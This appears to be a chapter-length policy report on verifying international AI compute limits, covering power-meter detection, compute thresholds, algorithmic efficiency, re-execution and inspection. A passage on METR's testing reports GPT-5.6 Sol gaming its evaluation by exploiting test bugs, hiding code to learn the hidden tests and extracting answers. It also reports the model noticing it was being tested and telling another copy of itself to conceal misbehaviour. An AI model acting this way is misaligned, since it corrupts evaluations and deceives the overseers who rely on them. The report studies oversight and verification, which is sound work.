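In tests on simulated five-minute recordings of power use, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

A rate of 1% still means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a full day of readings into one test, designed to raise a false alarm on no more than one day in a thousand. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The most effective disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the day-long test still caught 87% of such runs. The disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, although they measured this only on a very small model.

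The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the readings came from a model of a data centre. The training part of that model draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. The method detects a regular rhythm in power draw, which other work, including some kinds of inference, can also produce. Operators may install equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid, and this could remove the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

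### From a detection to an amount

If an agreement bans large training runs at a site that may only run inference, detecting one such run is enough to show a violation, just as a vessel's position can prove that it entered a closed area. Checking a limit on the number of training operations requires measuring how much training took place.

In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a whole site, the method still detected training in every five-minute reading when they reduced the main run's share of the site's AI power from 90% to 20%. If the 10,000 chips from the earlier example ran at 50% of peak for 90 days, and their operations were divided in proportion to power, the main run would have used 3.5 × 10^25 operations at the 90% share and 0.8 × 10^25 at the 20% share. The method would detect training in both cases, but only the larger run would exceed the EU threshold. Kimpson and colleagues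 say that measuring a run's size would require the total energy, which only weakly limits the amount of computation when an operator is trying to cheat.

Probes on individual chips could narrow the gap by letting a verifier count the chip-hours spent on training. Baker and colleagues propose something similar, in which the verifier checks that every chip-hour has the power pattern expected from work the operator has declared. Suppose probes showed that 2,000 of the 10,000 chips trained one model throughout the 90 days. That model would have used at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, but if the chips ran at 50% of peak it would have used 0.8 × 10^25, which is below it. The verifier would therefore still need to know how efficiently the chips ran.

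## What computation does not say about the trained model

Even if a verifier knew that a developer had spent exactly 2 × 10^25 operations on training a model, that number would be a poor guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists estimates of training compute beside a score for each model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and its March 2023 version scores 126. Mistral Large 2 took the same amount, and its November 2024 version scores 129. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took about 50% more and scores 142.

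The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet represents more than a year of progress.

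### What an exact count leaves open

A site's total doesn't show how much computation went into any one model, because the site may have trained several models or done only part of one model's training. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any one cluster could supply, so the company trained it across several. If two sites each put 6 × 10^24 operations into the same model, each site's total is under the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over it. A verifier who checked each site correctly would still have to find out that the two were working together.

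The number of operations also doesn't reflect the data a model was trained on. A model trained on chemistry papers will have different abilities from one trained on children's stories, even if both took the same number of operations. Better data can raise a model's general ability without any extra computation. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains people attribute to better algorithms may come from better data.

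Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers tune it with examples, feedback and practice problems. Post-training can change a model a great deal with little computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and gives it a score of 133. A month later its developer released R1, made by tuning V3 to reason step by step before answering. R1's total was only about 6% higher, at 3.5 × 10^24 operations, but it scored 140.

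A developer can also train a small model on text written by a larger one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the small model's total should then include the computation used to train the large one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and the small one 2 × 10^24. Under a rule that counts only the final run, the small model used a fifth of the EU threshold, although its developer might not have been able to make it without the large one. If the large model belongs to another company, the developer could leave out that model's computation and still declare its own operations correctly and completely.

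Finally, a trained model can do better if its user uses more computation for each answer. On an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and 41 with it off, though its training was the same in both cases.

### GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about a sixth as many. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the index (Epoch's range is 135 to 143) and GPT-5 scores 150.0 (147 to 156). These ranges don't overlap, so measurement error in the scores is unlikely to explain the difference. The compute figures are less certain. Epoch marks its GPT-5 estimate as speculative but considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more.

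Epoch AI's explanation is post-training. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training. The reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made extra post-training much more useful, and Epoch estimates that they could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train with the new methods would perform about as well as one that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train without them. The total cost would be $22 million instead of $202 million.

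OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because tuning a larger model takes more experiments and more high-quality data, and rivals were already ahead in coding.

These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop in total, including experiments. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that experiments, rather than training runs or inference, took most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024. A verifier who measured only the final runs would therefore have seen computation fall between the two models, even though the total across OpenAI's chips probably rose.

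Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception. Expanding post-training took little extra compute because it had been a small part of the total. Once post-training makes up a large share, tripling it takes nearly as much extra compute as tripling the total, so Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from each training operation. It rises over time, much as catchability does in fishing. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Estimates of the yearly increase range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

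The lowest estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, is that the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 3 each year. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the work with the method behind the Epoch index, on a scale that puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They assume that:

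ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If k stays the same, a rise in b lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations:

yearly fall in operations needed = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in computation but not in method. They found three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is as much as a model's score would rise with about six times the computation, since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

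The answer depends heavily on k, for which there are data from only 12 models. The yearly fall is a factor of 5 with the k from the first Llama family, 4 with Llama 2, and 20 with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, so their full range is 1 to 50. Their second estimate, which follows the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, is a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

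The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does not need k. For each level of ability, it takes the first model to reach that level and each later one that did so with less computation than any before, and fits a line through them. The models date from 2023 to 2025. The median fall in computation across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to some levels, chosen by judgement, was about 60-fold.

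If Epoch has underestimated the computation of even one model, a line through the models that used the least computation can make the fall look too steep. Ho and colleagues tried a similar calculation and got results from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. They considered it less reliable than their main method. MIRI doesn't fully trust its own result either. It forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 200.

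| Estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3 times | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | Progress among the most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 9 times (3 to 40) | Progress among the models with the best algorithms |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | Catching up with a level that someone has already reached |
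| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 times | The same |

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate matters to an authority estimating how soon a second developer could match a dangerous model. The frontier rate is more useful for predicting what the leading developer will build under a fixed limit.

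The rates implied by pairs of models in Epoch AI's table vary almost as widely. Google's Gemma 3 27B appeared two years after GPT-4, used about a ninth of the computation and scored 5 points higher, which implies that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 3 a year. Gemma 2 9B matched Claude 2's score less than a year later with about a ninth of the computation, a factor of 10 a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within half a point of GPT-5 after eight and a half months with about a seventh of the computation, a factor of 15 a year. Epoch considers its compute figures for Claude 2 and GPT-5 speculative, and three pairs are too few to establish an average.

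A single change of method can also produce a gain far larger than any yearly rate. By the formula above, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's computation to reach GPT-5's score with unchanged algorithms, but it used a sixth of GPT-4.5's computation. Taken literally, this means algorithms became about 160 times more efficient in less than six months. More likely, a k measured on Llama models does not describe a model that relies on the new reasoning methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress may change k itself.

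### What a fixed limit allows two years later

The table shows how these rates would affect a limit of 10^25 operations. The second column gives the operations needed after two years to match a model that takes 10^25 today. The third gives the number of chips that could do that work in 90 days, if each has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of it.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for 90 days |
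|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^25 | 2,570 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 286 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 71 |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^23 | 32 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | fewer than 1 |

If efficiency improves 3 times a year, the work still needs a few hundred chips, which are hard to hide. At 16 times a year, it needs fewer than 16 H100s, the threshold above which the model treaty's hardware rules apply. The estimates in the last two rows hold only if very high rates, measured over a short period, continue for two more years. They also leave out memory, and a handful of chips may not have enough to hold the model. Even at 6 times a year, an authority would have to cut its limit to about a thirty-sixth of its current level within two years to keep the same models out of reach.

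If the authority leaves the limit where it is, models will keep improving under it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 a year to ability on their scale if developers stopped increasing their training compute. The most capable models have gained about 0.55 a year. On these figures, a cap on training compute would remove a little under half of the yearly progress. The 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the cap could remove anywhere from about 10% to 80% of the progress.

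This assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, which may be wrong if the limit also covers experiments. In an article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reports from a literature review and some small tests that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Their effects did not show up reliably at small scale. A limit on all of a developer's computation might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, while a limit on each training run would not restrict the experiments.

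### Thresholds as a filter and as a measure of risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter in regulation, because it tends to rise with a model's ability, regulators can know it before the model is finished, and outsiders can in principle check it. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and say that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, such as testing, but should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

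Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current compute thresholds are likely to fail. She thinks the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She prefers thresholds that change over time and an index that combines several measures of risk.

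Both sides accept that computation is an imperfect measure. They disagree mainly about whether a filter based on it picks out the right models. The figures from Epoch AI allow a rough test of this.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |
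| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |

GPT-4 is above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, while Kimi K2.5 is well below it but scores 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 also scores slightly higher than Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much computation in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the threshold, so a small error in the estimate of its training computation could mean it is above.

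Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make it easier to verify but would make the problem worse. On these estimates, the higher threshold would cover GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but miss GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* reports that, at its release, GPT-5 scored highest of the 136 models Epoch tracked.

Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^24 operations would cover both Chinese models, but also Llama 3-70B, which scores below GPT-4. More developers would come under examination, and verifiers would need greater precision. At the example site with 10,000 chips, about 4.6 × 10^24 operations remained unexplained over 90 days even under the most favourable set of assumptions about a power meter, which is more than the lower threshold.

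A defender of thresholds could reply that the missed models were no longer the most advanced. By late 2026, GPT-5 ranked 71st of the 242 models tracked by Epoch AI, and the best model scored 173. A filter aimed at the newest and largest projects may still catch those projects. This is hard to test because companies rarely publish compute figures. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, which both score 161.

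Hooker's criticism is convincing against a rule that treats models under a fixed threshold as safe. Heim and Koessler's narrower proposal is easier to defend if the authority lowers the threshold as algorithms improve and can also examine models below it. The EU's AI Act already allows it to examine such models, since the European Commission can designate a model that has not reached 10^25 operations.

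### Testing the model directly

An agreement could limit what models can do instead of limiting computation. The verifier would then have to test the models, and a general score like the ECI is a poor basis for a legal limit. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and several did worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Two models with the same score can therefore have different strengths, just as two catches of the same weight can contain different species. Some benchmarks also contain many errors, and results depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation the model may use to answer.

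METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, but it doesn't necessarily work for two hours itself.

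In June 2026, METR reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

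| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating attempts as failures can make the model look less able than it is, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

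Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would comply under the first method and violate the ban under the other two. Even if the parties agreed to use the first method, its interval runs from well below the limit to well above it, so the operator or a rival state could reasonably dispute any finding.

The problem was smaller for less capable models. METR had earlier estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but still far below a 24-hour limit. As models improve, fewer of the existing tasks are hard enough to show where their abilities end, so the measurement becomes least certain for the models that matter most to an agreement.

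METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A treaty verifier would be in a weak position if its finding relied on figures from the company it was checking.

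The testing also depended on OpenAI, which gave METR access to the finished model, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and the model's written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

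The model may also notice that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI detected and disclosed these cases. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR says that testing before release cannot settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

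## Which further checks could verify an AI limit

An agreement could combine a limit on computation with tests of the model. For example, it could require any developer whose training run reaches 10^26 operations to pause, submit the partly trained model to safety tests that the parties have agreed on, and continue only afterwards. Computation would then serve as the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and the parties would use the tests to judge whether the model is dangerous.

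### Four questions for the verifier

Suppose a state declares its data centres, one training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the results of the tests at the pause. The verifier has to answer four questions, which correspond to the four tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish:

- Does the state have chips that it did not declare?
- Does the declared work explain everything that the known chips did?
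- Did the declared run take place as described?
- Did the testers examine the model that this run had produced?

A verifier has to answer all four questions, because a state that wants to break the rule will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If the chance of detection is 90% for three of the questions and 20% for the fourth, a careful cheat faces a 20% risk, even if the verifier raises the other three to 99%. A state could also commit small violations in several places that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

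The size of the limit makes the question about hidden chips easier to answer. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and sustains half of it, a state needs about 12,700 hidden chips to reach 10^26 operations within six months. A few hundred would take decades. But the earlier example of an ownership cap assumed a 3% uncertainty in a world total of one million chips. That is 30,000 chips, more than twice what the state would need.

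### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. Three are technical and three rely on people.

| Layer | Questions it could help answer | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | All four, if chips stop working without permission | Some chips have the features, but probably not in a form that would withstand a state |
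| Taps on network cables | Whether the declared run took place, and whether the chips did other work | Nobody has a complete way to interpret the data |
| Power and other sensors, with re-execution | The same two | Meters exist, but the secure facilities for re-execution do not |
| Whistleblower programmes | All four | Could start soon, with unclear reliability |
| Interviews with staff | All four | Could start soon, with unclear reliability |
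| National intelligence | All four | States already do this, with unclear reliability |

Taps and sensors alone can't cover all four questions. The verifier also needs separate, secure chips for testing the model and a record of where each chip has been and who has owned it since it left the factory.

### Chips that record their own work

Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If operators could not disable it unnoticed, that software could make the chip sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which model. The verifier would then compare the certificates with the declaration.

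A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program on information that neither reveals to the other. For the tests at 10^26 operations, the operator would supply the model, the verifier would supply the test questions, and the chip would release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

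Designers could also make chips that stop working without regular permission. A hidden data centre would become useless once its permission ran out. But whoever grants permission could also shut down another country's chips. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Ansari considers the political objection harder to overcome than the technical one.

The on-chip layer would show most clearly what a chip computed, but it depends on hardware that the suspected party owns and may have designed. Such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips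 in 2023. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the existing features were better suited to checking a single chip than a training run across thousands.

### Taps and limits on the network

Chips that train one model together exchange large amounts of data. Devices on the cables could log random samples of this traffic, and the verifier could check whether they fit the declared work. The verifier would learn the most from the links between individual chips, but these carry around a terabyte a second, and inserting a tap would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry roughly a tenth as much, but the verifier would learn less from them. Even their traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the device could keep only a sample. Working out from the sample which program the chips ran is an unsolved problem.

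*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting communication between groups of chips at sites that may only run finished models. Answering users in text takes far less of this communication than training a large model does. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. A single group would need about 50 years to do 10^26 operations at half of peak speed. According to the report, this requires physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code.

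The method works only if training needs fast connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The researchers he cites say it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced models. If it can, an agreement would have to set the bandwidth limit much lower, and eventually the limit would interfere with ordinary use.

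### Repeating part of the training

The experiments with power meters showed that sensors leave between a few per cent and all of a chip's capacity unexplained, depending on what else the verifier knows. Sensors also cannot confirm what the declared work was. Re-execution addresses this by repeating a small part of that work.

During training, an operator saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. For re-execution, the operator gives the verifier the training program, the data and the checkpoints. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, reruns the declared steps from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.

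Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 such segments and the verifier repeats 20 of them. That takes 2 × 10^24 operations, or about 46 days on 1,000 chips at half of peak speed. If 100 segments are false, the verifier has an 88% chance of picking at least one, by the same calculation as for camera footage of fishing. If only ten are false, the chance is 18%. Baker and colleagues therefore propose repeating a few segments and running tests that need less computation on all of them.

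A match proves that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the operator took them, since somebody might construct a record that passes the check without having done the training. Researchers have proposed making such forgery harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order of training data, neither of which the operator could choose. Another test checks whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data most recently used to train it, as a model in training normally does.

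Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and a new method of deception might defeat them. A random data order does not work when a model generates its own practice material during training, because the material does not exist in advance. This gap matters more as developers put more of their computation into post-training.

The results also rarely match exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. In some training experiments these differences were small compared with the discrepancies that false records produced, so a verifier could set a tolerance. For inference, Baker and colleagues identify six causes of variation and a fix for each, which suggests that operators could make the results exactly repeatable.

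This check should not require anyone to give a rival state a copy of an unreleased model. The proposed solution is a small data centre that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, so the operator cannot alter the results. The operator controls the building's communications and watches what leaves, so the verifier takes away only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues list building such a centre among the open tasks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it "a tall order".

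Re-execution can also show that the safety tests were run on the right model. At the pause, the operator could give the verifier a hash of the checkpoint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file is altered. The testers can check that their model has the same hash. The verifier then repeats the training steps just before and just after the pause, using that checkpoint. If both match, the tested model belongs to the declared run. The tests may still measure danger poorly, as METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

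### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out

A site's outer connections are easier to watch than the thousands of links inside it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose sending everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips through one kind of gateway device. It would work as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden information, and evens out the timing.
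2. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data that match them in a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded output.

The verifier never sees the contents, and the operator cannot change them afterwards without changing the hash. Passive optical splitters copy the light signal in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment sent without trusting the other's processors. About 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic the site handles.

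The proposal addresses the second and third questions, on unexplained work and the declared run, but not the search for hidden sites. The verifier checks only what crosses the boundary, which is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving but does not directly detect the work. An operator who trained a model in secret and used it to answer customers would risk discovery, because the declared model would not give the same answers when the verifier repeated the work. If the operator kept the secret model inside the cluster and used it there, the verifier would need other evidence, even though the operator would already have violated the invented rule.

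An operator could also leak information across the boundary by using the slight variations in a model's answers that occur for legitimate technical reasons. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making the computation exactly repeatable would nearly eliminate the leak. The building would also need physical monitoring to rule out other channels, such as radio.

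Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled around 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They note that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed. An operator could therefore test the idea at one site quite soon, but a test with a cooperative operator would not show that it works against an uncooperative state.

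### Staff, interviews and intelligence

People can supply evidence about all four questions without new equipment. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A state could keep the group small and choose its members for their loyalty. People who fear the same punishment also do not decide independently. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may soon do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to notice a violation.

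A whistleblower in a police state may have no safe phone or computer, so the proposed programme would send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the operator could not tell who had reported something. Staff could read the parts of the declaration that cover their own work and tell the verifier whether they are accurate. An engineer who knows nothing about a secret project may still know that the declared project used half as many chips as the declaration states.

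In interviews, the verifier looks for inconsistencies in the accounts of people who may not want to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, but a third country may have no way to judge their claims. All three methods also strengthen the technical checks, because tampering with thousands of meters or chips requires people who could reveal it.

### How nuclear inspectors keep a measurement valid

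Nuclear safeguards combine nearly all of these elements, and inspectors can weigh the material being tracked. Plant operators measure material as it enters and leaves an area, and count the stock at intervals. Inspectors check the figures with a mass balance. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380, its closing stock should be 120. If the count gives 117, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. At a hypothetical plant that processes 8 tonnes a year with a measurement error of 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten times that amount. Nuclear accounting therefore has the same weakness as compute accounting, because the same percentage error can hide more at a larger site.

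The IAEA compensates with cameras and seals. Once an inspector has measured a container and sealed it, the measurement stays valid as long as the seal is intact, so nobody has to reopen it. Inspectors also check a plant's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

Much of this would transfer to AI. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips, and then seal the server cabinets and install cameras so that the count stays valid between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that states could begin such inspections immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Ansari also rates inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

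A sealed container holds the same amount of plutonium next month, while a sealed chip keeps performing new operations. A seal can therefore keep a count of the chips valid, but it cannot measure what they did. Inspectors of a nuclear plant can also check the closing stock, but computation leaves only a model, whose size does not show how much computation went into it.

Nuclear practice also offers a realistic standard for security. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. A state may be able to open and alter one chip in a laboratory, but altering thousands this way would be impractical. He worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run and which a seal would not reveal.

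The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and it refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, because it cannot punish anyone itself. An AI verifier would need similar arrangements for doubtful results, which will be common if power readings and repeated calculations have wide margins of error. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties.

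### Fishing vessels were tracked, and catches still exceeded the limits

A sceptic can argue that verifying an AI limit will fail, as it did in fishing. Fishing authorities had advantages that an AI verifier would lack, including a product they could weigh and decades of experience, yet they failed to hold fleets to their limits. Tracked vessels overfished cod in the Barents Sea and misreported cod catches in New England, and Japan's fleet overfished southern bluefin tuna although satellite tracking was apparently among its controls.

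On this view, AI limits will work less well than fishing limits. A chip's location reveals less than a vessel's track, because a chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work without moving or showing any visible difference. The checks that could tell the two apart are unfinished. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so even a limit that everyone obeys loses its effect. An agreement would then restrain honest parties but not determined cheats, and would give governments false confidence.

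The fishing record supports the first part of this argument, since vessels exceeded tonnage limits, sometimes by a large margin, where authorities relied on positions and the fleet's own reports. But detected overfishing of Barents Sea cod ended after countries added controls on transfers at sea and on foreign landings in port. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, but the outcome contradicts the claim that a tracked limit must fail.

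Those port checks worked because fish have to be brought ashore somewhere. The sceptic's case therefore depends on whether AI has a comparable place where a verifier can check what is being limited.

AI is easier to check than fishing in one respect. Fishing vessels make too many port calls for anyone to inspect them all, but relatively few sites could do a training run above 10^26 operations, which would take even 100,000 chips about 23 days. If an agreement covered 100 such sites, a verifier with 1,000 inspectors could station ten at each and watch them all year, which no fisheries authority can do with its fleet.

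In other respects AI is harder:

- A model is a file. Copying it takes nothing away from the original, so a mass balance cannot reveal a missing copy, and a one-terabyte model fits on a drive that a person can carry.
- It crosses no dock. The nearest equivalent is the data centre's outer connection, where Cankaya and colleagues want to put their device.
- Nobody has to sell it. Southern bluefin came to light in Japan's markets because undeclared fish are worth little until someone buys them. A developer can use a secret model for its own research, and no customer or market record would show it.
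- Inspection exposes secrets. A skipper who opens the hold loses some time. A developer who opens its systems could lose the model itself, which is why so much of the proposed equipment exists to keep the inspector from seeing things.

Late detection is also less useful for an AI limit than for a fishing limit. If a fleet catches 1,000 tonnes too much, managers can deduct the excess from next year's quota, and the stock may recover. Ansari points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights.

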